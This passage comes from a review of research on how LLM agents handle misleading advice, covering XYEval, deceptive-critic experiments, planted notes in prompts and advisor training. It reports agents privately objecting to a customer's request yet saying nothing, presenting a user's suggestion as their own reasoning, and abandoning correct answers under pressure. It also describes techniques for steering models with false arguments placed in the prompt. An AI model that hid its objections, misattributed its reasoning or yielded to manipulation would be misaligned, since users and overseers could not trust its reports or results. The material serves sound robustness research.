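3. The program adds the suggestion to the user's instructions. The original request stays in place and the grading does not change, so the agent can still succeed by ignoring the suggestion.

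A user's suggestion carries more authority than an advisor's, because the agent works for the user. Yang and colleagues told their agents to treat advice only as a reference, so an agent could ignore BUTLER without disobeying anyone. An agent that ignores its user should have good reason to think the user is wrong. Some of the compliance in XYEval may therefore come from deference to users, which is usually desirable, and the same models might be less likely to follow an advisor.

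The table shows each model's score without and with the misleading suggestion.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
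| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| MCP-Atlas (research with tools) | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 79.6 → 58.8 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 66.9 → 55.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 46.8 → 41.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 |

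Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest relative drop, 46.7% on Terminal-Bench, where it solved 60 of 89 tasks without the suggestion and 32 with it. The one gain was Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved three more of the 200 tasks with the suggestion. Wu and colleagues write that the suggestion led it to explore without doing harm, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

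They also calculated the losses only for tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion, and treat these losses as the pure effect of the bad advice. This makes the losses look larger. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 25.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved before, while its overall score fell by only 9.1%. But the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so their behaviour varies from run to run, and they would fail some of these tasks on a second attempt even without a suggestion. Claude's two figures can both be true only if it also solved about a third of the tasks it had failed before, and a misleading suggestion is unlikely to have helped it do so. The fall in the overall score is therefore a better measure.

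The table is also an unreliable ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 has the smallest relative loss on three of the six benchmarks, but the models did not all receive the same suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT 5.5 received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's very large loss may be partly due to its being good at writing suggestions that mislead it.

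In customer service, a simulated customer made the suggestion during the conversation. Losses were between 26% and 53% with airline customers, while results with telephone customers ranged from a 29% loss to a slight gain. Each kind of business had only two possible suggestions, such as upgrading to business class or cancelling the reservation, so the results depend heavily on those particular suggestions.

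Following the customer's suggestion was also not always clearly a mistake. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change the small T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve the problem and asked for that instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the customer to confirm, then cancelled the order and refunded $2,772.44. XYEval counts this as a failure, but a human employee might well have done the same, since it was the customer's own order. Wrong suggestions about a software bug are a clearer test, because the user wants the bug fixed whatever they suggest.

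Normally, the simulated customer dropped the suggestion as soon as the agent objected. In a harder version, the customer gave in only after a full explanation. Wu and colleagues report that this made performance worse, but the difference was at most five tasks in any of the nine comparisons, and in one the score improved. Telling the agent to expect such customers made a much larger difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss with airline customers shrank from 53.3% to 15.6%.

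### Did the agents notice that the advice was wrong?

GPT-3.5 failed with bad advice mostly because it ran out of steps. The models in XYEval took about as many turns with the misleading suggestion as without it, so when they failed, they had generally finished with the wrong result. A wrong result is harder to spot from outside than an unfinished run.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to find the points at which an agent agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. Agreement occurred almost only in failed runs and usually began early. Disagreement was more common in successful runs. In some of these, the agent disagreed right away, and in others only after tests and other results had shown the suggestion to be wrong. The fall in scores shows that the suggestions caused failures, but the link between agreement and failure doesn't prove that agreement was the cause, because a hard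 task makes it harder both to see through a bad suggestion and to find the right solution.

When agents followed a suggestion, they mostly accepted it as fact without examining it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 53.5% of such cases and GPT 5.5 in 89.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 complied despite expressing doubts in 19.0% of its cases, more than any other model. Agents cited the user's authority as their reason in only 2% to 10% of cases. This is some evidence that they weren't knowingly deferring to the user, but a model can give a suggestion extra weight because of its source without writing that it does.

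Some agents presented the suggestion as their own idea. In one software task, the user suggested changing a function called "stack", and Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". In the two models examined, such first-person claims were more than twice as common with the suggestion as without it. This may make an agent less likely to question the idea later, because its record contains what looks like its own reasoning for it.

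The customer-service tests come closest to showing an agent that sees a problem with a request and complies anyway, because they record both the agent's private reasoning and what it tells the customer. On average, the private reasoning contained an objection to the customer's request in 92.1% of conversations. Among the conversations with an objection, Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned it to the customer in 23.0%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.8%.

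This fits the gap that Robinson and colleagues found between rating advice and following it. It is better evidence in one respect, because the objection arose unprompted during the task. But an agent that doesn't voice its objection may still ignore the suggestion and do the job correctly. Speaking up did not guarantee success either, as the three Gemini models were silent less often with the insistent customers but did slightly worse overall.

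### General and specific warnings

Wu and colleagues tried two warnings in the agent's instructions. The general one explained the XY problem and told the agent to evaluate the user's suggestions critically. The specific one quoted the misleading suggestion and called it a deliberate distractor. Each cell below gives the relative change in score with no warning, the general warning and the specific warning.

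| Relative change in score, % | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | −25.9 / −15.0 / −0.6 | −37.2 / −20.1 / −1.8 | −26.5 / −7.3 / −6.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −10.9 / −11.1 / +1.3 | −9.2 / −6.7 / −0.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | −46.7 / −18.3 / −3.3 | −34.4 / −16.4 / −3.3 | −20.0 / +1.7 / +4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −11.2 / +4.3 / +11.7 | −11.6 / −2.6 / +14.3 | −6.3 / +0.1 / +11.3 |

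(The paper prints figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash with warnings on SWE-bench Verified but also states that this test did not take place, so the table omits them.)

The general warning removed more than half of the loss on Terminal-Bench for all three models, but it hardly helped with software repair. One possible reason is that bug reports often contain the user's own ideas about the cause, and many of these are useful. An agent can't simply discount them all, and a general warning doesn't help it tell which ones are wrong.

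The specific warning removed most of the loss in nearly every case, which confirms that the content of the suggestions caused the loss, not just the extra text. The warning is not a practical defence, because whoever writes it must already know that the suggestion is wrong. It also gives the agent new information. On Humanity's Last Exam, all three models did better with a misleading suggestion and a specific warning than with neither. The suggestion came from a model that knew the answer and had to point away from it, so an agent that knew the suggestion was wrong could rule out that approach.

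XYEval has no condition in which the user makes a helpful suggestion, so it can't measure discernment. An agent that ignored every suggestion from its user would get a perfect result. The general warning might have made the models better at judging suggestions, or only more likely to reject them. In the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, which included helpful advice, a warning also made the agents benefit less from that advice.

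### When a critic rejects the right answer

An advisor can also comment on what the agent has already done. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025), one model answered questions and a second criticised the answers. The first model was told to change its answer only if the criticism justified it. The tests use models from April 2025 or earlier and involve single answers instead of a series of actions, but they separate the kinds of pressure better than the later studies do.

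The weakest critic had no information and simply picked a stock sentence saying that the answer looked wrong. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on school science questions from 96.5% to 76.0%. The accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, fell only from 98% to 93%.

Other critics made up their arguments. One cited invented studies and experts in a scholarly tone, and another used conversational persuasion, such as asking whether the model was really sure. The table shows accuracy after one round with critics that reject every answer. In the second test, WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence.

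| Accuracy, % | Science: alone | Scholarly critic | Conversational critic | WinoGrande: alone | Scholarly critic | Conversational critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 54.6 | 63.6 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 97.2 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 95.4 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 77.5 |

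GPT-4o's 39.8% is worse than guessing between two options. The critic always called the answer wrong, so each time GPT-4o gave in on a question it had got right, it switched to the wrong option. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, held up much better. Ming and colleagues see no consistent difference between the two styles of criticism across all models, but the conversational critic did more harm to o3-mini and o4-mini in 15 of 16 comparisons. These two models therefore seem to have been better at dismissing invented evidence than at withstanding doubt.

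A critic that rejects only right answers does more damage than one that rejects every answer. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 44.1% alone, 33.9% with a scholarly critic that rejected everything, and 18.4% with one that rejected only right answers. In the last case, it gave up 58% of its right answers. The critic that rejected everything also led it to correct 31% of its wrong answers, which made up for part of the loss.

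The strongest critics quoted real web pages. They reduced most models' accuracy by more than 50%, and o4-mini was the exception. But this test included only questions for which web pages plausibly supported another answer. One question was which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic bottles, but the critic cited pages explaining that aluminium production uses coke made from crude oil. A model that changes its answer in response is not obviously gullible. The best response might be to say that both answers are defensible, but even when the instructions allowed this, no model did so in more than 27% of cases.

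BUTLER's repeated suggestions could keep an agent stuck, but repeated criticism had a different effect. Over four rounds with a critic that always objected, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and back again, while o4-mini mostly kept its answer. Such a critic gives an agent a reason to abandon every answer, even a correct one.

### Why the losses differ so much

Both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.8. In XYEval, a misleading suggestion lowered its score by 6% to 16% across benchmarks. It lost 58% of its successes under the malicious advisor in Robinson and colleagues' study. The same model can therefore appear fairly resistant to misleading advice or very susceptible to it, depending on the test.

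| Study | Source of the advice | What the source knew | How often | Could the agent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Specialist model, honest | Only its training | Every step | By trying it, at the cost of a step |
| Ming and colleagues | Critic, told to reject answers | Nothing, its own knowledge or the web | After each answer | No |
| Wu and colleagues | User, apparently honest | The writer of the suggestion knew the solution | Usually once | Usually, with tools |
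| Robinson and colleagues | Advisor, told to mislead | The solution | Every decision | Only by reading what was in view |

Whether misleading advice is malicious or an honest error probably matters less than how well it is chosen to cause failure. XYEval imitates honest mistakes, but a model that knew the solution chose each mistake so that following it would lead to failure. Real users' mistakes are probably less harmful on average, since some don't affect the result. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied imperfect guidance in simulated games, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a fallible advisor like BUTLER. Wu and colleagues consider it the most similar earlier work to their own, but object that its games are artificial.

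Frequent advice gives an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that resists each harmful suggestion 80% of the time will resist five in a row only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). This may have contributed to the large losses in web navigation. But it can't be the main reason for the difference between the two studies, because the losses were almost as large in online purchases, where a single choice decided each task.

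The agent's ability to check the advice is a better explanation. In online purchases, a wrong choice was final, and the agent could not inspect the car or question the seller. Code changes were easier to judge because the agent could read the code, and malicious advice did the least damage there. In software repair, an agent can also run tests. When Wu and colleagues instructed two Gemini models to follow the user's misleading suggestion exactly, the models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 77.2% and 78.0% without any suggestion. The researchers attribute these successes to the tests, which let the models discover that the suggested repair had failed and try something else.

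## Do greater ability and better information protect an agent?

Greater ability and better information protect an agent only in part. Bad advice stopped GPT-3.5 from finishing many of its tasks but did GPT-4 little visible harm. In later experiments, however, larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones at resisting bad advice. A model is harder to mislead on problems that it solves reliably, but its success rate on them also has further to fall. Better information can raise an agent's success rate a great deal, yet a wrong suggestion may still lower it.

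### Two meanings of resistance

An agent may resist bad advice in the sense that it seldom follows harmful suggestions, or in the sense that its success rate hardly falls when it receives them. The two can diverge, because an agent that fails on its own has few successes to lose. Take two invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Solved alone | Successes spoiled by bad advice | Solved with bad advice | Loss |
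|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 10 | 5 (50%) | 5 | 5 points |
| Strong agent | 80 | 20 (25%) | 60 | 20 points |

Bad advice is twice as likely to spoil a success for the weak agent, but the strong agent loses four times as many successes because it succeeds more often without bad advice. The weak agent therefore looks more resistant if we compare only the loss in percentage points.

Bad advice can also rescue a task, for example by interrupting a loop or by being partly right. Let $p$ be an agent's success rate alone, $h$ the chance that the advice spoils a task it would have solved, and $g$ the chance that the advice rescues a task it would have failed. The advice then changes the success rate by

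$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h,$$

which is negative when $p > g/(g+h)$. Suppose $g$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.4 for two agents that treat advice in exactly the same way. If one of them solves 10% of tasks alone, it gains 5 percentage points. If the other solves 80%, it loses 30. So a larger loss does not prove that a stronger agent is more gullible.

In the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 won only 7.5% of its household games alone, so advice could not have lowered its win rate by more than 7.5 points. GPT-4 won 48.5% alone, and its win rate did not fall with advice. That is better evidence of resistance to bad advice than GPT-3.5's small drop is of weakness. It is not conclusive, because some of the suggestions were useful and may have offset the harm from others.

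### How advice turns from help to harm

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how the effect of a suggestion depends on whether the model could have solved the problem alone. They tested twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Nine took the main test, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15.

In separate tasks, the model solved each problem without help, judged whether a suggested answer was right, and solved the problem after seeing the suggestion. To estimate a model's competence on a problem, the researchers let it try 48 times without a suggestion. They used half of the attempts to choose problems of medium difficulty and the other half to measure competence, so that lucky guesses during selection would not distort the measurement. The suggestion came either from the user, who mentioned what a calculator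 had shown, or from a calculator that the model could call.

Some wrong suggestions were near misses, one higher than the right answer, such as 128 instead of 127. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, a near miss raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. It cut the share from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems that they usually solved alone, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems that they always solved alone.

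A wrong answer can help a model if it is close to the right one. If the right answer is 127 and the suggestion is 128, a model that would otherwise have written 163 may reach 127 by staying close to the suggestion. Kawada and Kellis found that suggesting a number also made nearby numbers more likely, often including the right one. An agent could benefit similarly from an advisor that sends it to the cabinet next to the right one. A random suggestion would rarely be close enough to help as much.

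The fall from 100% to 40.8% is larger in percentage points than the fall from 76.3% to 22.4%, but the models gave up a smaller share of their right answers in the first case (59% compared with at least 71%). So they were somewhat harder to mislead where they had always been right. In the statistical analysis of the arithmetic answers, models were also less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion on problems where they were more competent.

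In eight of the nine models, near misses began to do more harm than good at a competence between 0.16 and 0.47. The ninth had two such crossing points. Correct suggestions also helped less as competence rose, as one would expect when there are fewer mistakes to correct.

### Is it enough to know how reliable the advisor is?

These results give a condition for when an agent should take advice into account. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy without a suggestion, $P^+$ its accuracy with a correct one, and $P^-$ its accuracy with a wrong one. If the advisor is right with probability $r$, its advice helps on average when

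$$rP^+ + (1-r)P^- > G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-},$$

provided that correct suggestions lead to better answers than wrong ones. On the hardest problems, $P^-$ was higher than $G$, so even an advisor that always gave near misses would have helped. On the problems with $G = 0.763$ and $P^- = 0.224$, the advisor has to be much better. If we assume that a correct suggestion raises accuracy to 0.95, it must be right at least 74% of the time.

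An advisor that is right half the time would therefore help a model with some problems and harm it with others. A model that follows a rule based only on the advisor's reliability has to accept help on all of them or on none. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no such rule is optimal for any of their nine models.

That conclusion is too strong for very reliable advisors. When an advisor was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave near misses, always listening lowered the models' accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with listening only when it helped, while never listening lowered it by 18 to 35 points. Always listening to this advisor was the best rule for Qwen3 14B, because the reliability it needed from an advisor never rose above 68%. These estimates assume that all levels of competence between 0.1 and 0.9 are equally common, so a model that solves most of its problems easily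 would gain less from listening.

### Recognising a wrong answer and using it anyway

A model's ability ought to protect it when it can check a suggestion. Kawada and Kellis tested this with puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that all the given conditions hold. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

All twelve models adopted wrong suggestions in at least 93% of trials. When asked to judge the same suggestions and allowed to write out their reasoning, eleven of them rejected at least 90%. Qwen3 32B adopted every wrong suggestion when solving problems, despite rejecting all of them when judging. Robinson and colleagues had found a gap between rating advice and following it, but they reported only average ratings. This experiment matches each model's judgement of a suggestion with whether it followed that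 suggestion, so the gap can't come from models following only the suggestions they misjudged.

However, the answer format explains much of this failure. As solvers, the models had to give only an answer. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The ability they failed to use was therefore mostly one they had only when they could write out their reasoning.

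In a later test with physics and biology problems, the twelve models solving them could use up to 4,096 tokens for their working, but ten typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B was an exception. On circuit and gene-reading problems, it adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once. With working allowed, it adopted 45% in the third of its answers with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. Gemma set the length of its own working, so the difference between 45% and 21% may partly reflect which problems it worked on longest.

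The logic puzzles also show how much the two meanings of resistance can differ. Ministral 3B adopted more than 99% of the wrong suggestions. But it solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone, so following the suggestions could lower its accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

### A wrong route on a complete map

Kawada and Kellis studied single answers. Satla and Nagaraj's *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested whether misleading advice still harms an agent that makes a series of decisions and can see everything it needs to make them. The agent moves between connected locations and has to reach the one with the highest reward. The reward is 1 at this target, 0.7 at a decoy, and 0 everywhere else.

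An earlier test by the same researchers compared good and bad advice on two small grids. On average, 42 model versions reached the target in 78.8% of attempts with helpful directions and 3.8% with misleading ones. The researchers did not test the agents without advice, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from help and how much from harm.

They therefore built 96 maps with 16 to 33 locations each, including mazes, rooms with doorways and grids with obstacles. Each agent played every map under five conditions, with two wordings of the goal:

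1. It sees only the neighbouring locations and its own history, without advice.
2. It sees the same and receives a route to the target.
3. It sees the same and receives a route to the decoy.
4. It sees every connection and reward, without advice.
5. It sees every connection and reward and receives the route to the decoy.

The prompt repeated the suggested route at every decision without indicating whether it was any good. This resembled BUTLER's repetitive advice, except that here the whole route stayed the same throughout.

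The agents also had enough moves to recover from a mistake. For example, if the target was 4 moves from the start, the misleading route took 5 moves and the way from the decoy to the target took 7, the agent had 14 moves. It could follow the misleading route to its end, walk to the target and have 2 moves left. By contrast, GPT-3.5's step limit did not depend on how far bad advice had led it astray.

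The table shows how often each agent reached the target in 192 attempts per condition.

| Reached the target, % | Hidden map, no advice | Hidden map, helpful route | Hidden map, misleading route | Full map, no advice | Full map, misleading route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 19.8 | 93.2 | 11.5 | 70.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.1 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 79.7 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 99.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

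When the map was hidden, helpful advice raised success rates more than misleading advice lowered them. Helpful routes raised Command A's success rate by 73 percentage points, while misleading ones lowered it by 8. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with a misleading route than without one, though the difference could easily be chance. Since these agents rarely found the target without help, misleading advice could not lower their success rates much.

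When the agents had the full map, misleading routes lowered Command A's success rate by 18.75 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54. The 95% intervals for these losses are about 11 to 27 points and 6 to 21 points, so both losses are unlikely to be due to chance. A few attempts ended early because the agent gave an invalid answer or the service failed. Counting those attempts in the way that makes the losses smallest still leaves losses of 15 and 10 points.

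When given misleading advice, both agents reached the target far more often with the full map than with a hidden one. Command A's success rate was 52.1% instead of 11.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 66.1% instead of 19.8%. But the advice lowered both agents' success rates by more percentage points when they had the full map. For Command A, this is mostly because it had more successes to lose. It lost 26% of them with the full map and 42% with a hidden one. GPT-4.1-mini lost 17% of its successes with the full map and none with a hidden one, so the full map did not make it more resistant, whether measured in percentage points or as a share of successes.

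The agents could have found the better reward on the map and planned their own route to it, but copying the next step of the suggested route took less work. The prompt asked only for the name of the next location, which left little room for written planning. The full map also made the prompt much longer, so the comparison varies prompt length as well as the agent's knowledge.

### When a bad route starts well

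The harm from misleading advice depended on where the suggested route first departed from the correct one. On half of the maps, the routes to the target and to the decoy began with different steps. On these maps, misleading advice lowered Command A's score by 44.8 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 34.4, even when they had the full map. On the other half, the two routes shared their first steps, and both agents scored 7.3 points higher with the misleading route than without advice.

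If a misleading route starts out correctly, an agent that can see the map may follow it to make progress, then leave it where it turns toward the decoy. If the route is wrong from the first step, every step the agent copies is a mistake it may have to undo. This result resembles the one for near misses in arithmetic, which were also wrong as a whole but useful in part.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The two halves contain different maps, which may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the first steps on the same map. The losses are too large to be chance, but the gains could be, at only 7 more successes in 96 attempts for each agent.

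A smaller test suggests why a bad start hurts an agent's results. Satla and Nagaraj placed agents at the decoy on an open grid, with a history of how they got there and 12 moves left. Without a map, the agents almost never reached the target. With a full map, GPT-4.1-mini reached it in 18 of 24 attempts and Command A in only 8. Removing the old route from the prompt made no clear difference. Command A therefore usually failed to get from the decoy to the target even with all the information it needed, and probably not mainly because the bad advice was still in its prompt.

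A warning that a reward of 0.7 was not the best available hardly helped them find the target either, because they still did not know where to go instead. It did lead GPT-4.1-mini to keep making valid moves, which it had mostly failed to do without the warning.

### Why Gemini's result cannot be read

With the full map, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9 times without advice and 11 times with misleading advice. These similar counts are weak evidence that misleading advice doesn't affect it, because it rarely got far enough for the advice to matter. The program limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, and replies that reached this limit before naming a move ended 183 of the 192 attempts without advice and 181 of those with misleading advice. The 20 successes were the only attempts in which every reply was usable.

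Cut-off replies also affect Gemini's results with a hidden map. Misleading advice seems to have reduced its successes from 25 to 8, but cut-off replies ended 142 attempts without advice, 166 with the misleading route and only one with a helpful route. The advice may therefore have changed how long Gemini reasoned as well as where it went.

Satla and Nagaraj raised the reply limit to 8,192 tokens on 32 of the maps. With the full map, cut-off replies still ended 96 of 128 attempts, compared with 121 at the lower limit. Gemini reached the target in 4 of 64 attempts without advice and in 8 of 64 with the misleading route. With so few successes and so many attempts cut off, these results don't show whether Gemini resists bad advice.

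### The same claim in a different place

How an advisor presents a claim can matter more than whether the model knows the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 27B on 300 four-option exam questions that the model had already answered correctly in all seven trials. Each prompt included a note in favour of the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The model could write two to four sentences of reasoning before it answered.

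The note appeared at the end of the system message (the general instructions given before the user's message), at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. It either named an option alone or added a persuasive false argument. The table shows how often the model answered incorrectly, averaged over notes from the session's organiser and from another participant, in confident and hesitant wording.

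| Wrong answers, % | End of system message | Before the question | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note without an argument | 10.9 | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| Note with a false argument | 61.7 | 67.2 | 40.4 |

Without any note, the model was wrong 0.9% of the time. A bare claim did the most harm just before the model answered, while a false argument did the most harm before the question, perhaps because an argument read first shapes how the model understands the question. The experiment does not test this explanation. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message made only a small difference, so the note's position mattered more than which message contained it.

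Ni repeated the test with new wording. False arguments again led to more wrong answers when placed before the question (61.5%) than after the options (37.4%). For bare claims, the difference between the two positions nearly disappeared (12.5% before the question and 15.0% after the options). It is therefore uncertain how much it matters that Yang and colleagues put BUTLER's bare suggestions just before the request for the next command.

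Source and tone also had large effects. The model answered 6.6% of questions wrongly when a hesitant note from another participant followed the options, and 90.0% when a confident note from the organiser, containing a false argument, came before the question. The model had shown that it could answer all of these questions, so its ability alone gave it little protection against the organiser's note.

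A suggestion may still influence a model even when its source is labelled as hostile. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model received hints labelled as coming from various sources, including a professor, a dog and a malicious actor trying to mislead them. The malicious actor's hint still moved their answers slightly toward the suggested option on average. The effect was about a fifth as large as the dog's and an eighth as large as the professor's, and it varied widely between questions. A model that used the label correctly would have moved away from the suggestion or not moved at all.

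### What an earlier answer protects

An agent usually meets advice in the middle of a task, when its record already contains some of its own reasoning. Ni imitated this with 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model first answered each question without advice. In some conditions, the prompt then showed the model that answer and its reasoning before giving the advice.

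| | No earlier answer shown | Own reasoning and answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after a bare wrong claim | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Right answers lost after a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a bare correct claim | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Seeing its earlier answer protected the model's right answers very well against a bare claim and less well against an argument, but it also protected wrong answers. Part of the fall in corrections was unrelated to advice, because the model changed its wrong answers less often when it saw them again, even if it got no advice. After subtracting this effect, the share of wrong answers fixed by a bare correct claim was still about 40 percentage points lower.

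The model's worked solution gave just as much protection when the prompt attributed it to another participant. So the protection probably doesn't come from the model favoring its own ideas. A worked solution gives the model something to compare with the claim, whoever wrote it. The final answer without the reasoning gave less protection against a false argument.

The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because some of the "wrong" advice may have been right. A second model checked the exam's answer key and disputed about 11% of the answers it examined. On the questions that passed this check, the protection was smaller, and for false arguments it was no longer statistically significant.

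Qwen3.5 27B is also unusually easy to sway. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to twelve reasoning models, and Qwen3.5 27B switched to the suggested answer 44.6% of the time, more than any other. Ni cites another study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen's right answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half of its score on command-line tasks when a user made a misleading suggestion. Because a model can resist bad advice in one setting and be very susceptible to it in another, it is doubtful that resistance is a single trait.

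### Do larger models follow less bad advice?

Comparing models from the same family is the best way to see whether size helps. The table shows how often the arithmetic models in Kawada and Kellis's experiment adopted three kinds of wrong suggestions. The last column uses the wrong answer the model gave most often when solving the problem alone, and the middle column uses other wrong numbers of similar size.

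| Wrong suggestions adopted, % | Near miss | Similar wrong number | Model's own usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 | 92.3 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2 | 88.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 34.5 | 84.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.8 | 66.3 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 46.7 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.7 | 66.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.2 | 62.6 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 31.6 | 55.5 | 93.9 |
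| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9 | 6.6 | 65.4 |

Larger models generally adopted fewer wrong suggestions in the Qwen and Gemma families, but more in the Llama family. The near-miss figures come from problems that each model solved only some of the time, so the stronger models faced harder problems. This is a reasonable way to compare how models treat advice when they are unsure, but it leaves out a major advantage of strong models, that they are unsure less often. Only 55 of the first 6,000 problems were of medium difficulty for Gemma 4 31B.

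The last column shows that even larger models tended to adopt their own usual mistakes. Nearly every model did so almost every time, and Gemma 4 31B, which rejected most other wrong numbers, did so in about two thirds of cases. An agent might therefore be especially likely to accept wrong advice from an advisor built from the same model, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. BUTLER's errors may have been easier for GPT-4 to spot because the two were very different kinds of model.

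How often a model adopts a suggested answer depends on its training as well as its size. On word problems, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the suggested answer 25,322 times, while the older Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of parameters, did so 34,564 times.

Size and skill also played a limited role in other comparisons. In *Lie to Me*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to the suggested answer 26.3% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 did so 34.0% of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how well models reasoned without a suggestion and how well they withstood a wrong one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best without suggestions but became very vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a justification written by another model. Such justifications lowered performance by 34% on average,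 while the two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion lowered it by 11% and 7%. Robinson and colleagues also found little connection between skill and resistance, but tested too few tasks to rule one out.

Commercial models also follow misleading advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ChatGPT followed 74% of wrong hints on medical questions, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. They followed nearly all of the correct hints, so they had some ability to tell correct hints from wrong ones, but not much.

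Most of these tests use single questions, so an agent can't try something and see what happens, but they do show that stronger models can also fall for bad advice. Greater ability still offers some protection, because a model is less likely to adopt a wrong answer to a problem it can solve reliably, and stronger models can reliably solve more problems. The most capable models also loop less, so GPT-3.5's trouble with BUTLER is probably much rarer now.

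## How can advice be made to help more than it harms?

Models can often recognise bad advice and still follow it, so making the agent more capable solves only part of the problem. As already mentioned, a program can partly fix this by dropping suggestions that are not on the list of permitted actions, describing failed calls instead of quoting them, or warning the agent that a suggestion may be wrong. Newer methods go further: some train the advisor to give advice that works, one learns when to ask for advice, and one rates each suggestion before it can influence the agent.

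### Training an advisor on what the agent does next

BUTLER learned to copy an expert's moves. Nothing in its training penalised a suggestion for confusing another model. Polezhaev and colleagues instead reward their advisor, which they call a critic, only when the agent goes on to succeed. Their method, Caddie, works as follows:

1. The agent starts a task, and the program stops it at a random step. In ALFWorld, this is somewhere from step 2 to step 10.
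2. The critic reads the record so far and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice.
3. For each piece, the program restores the same situation, adds the advice to the prompt and lets the agent continue to the end.
4. The advice earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. The program adjusts the critic's weights to make the successful advice more likely. The agent's weights never change.

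The size of the adjustment depends on how each reward $R_i$ compares with the other 15:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

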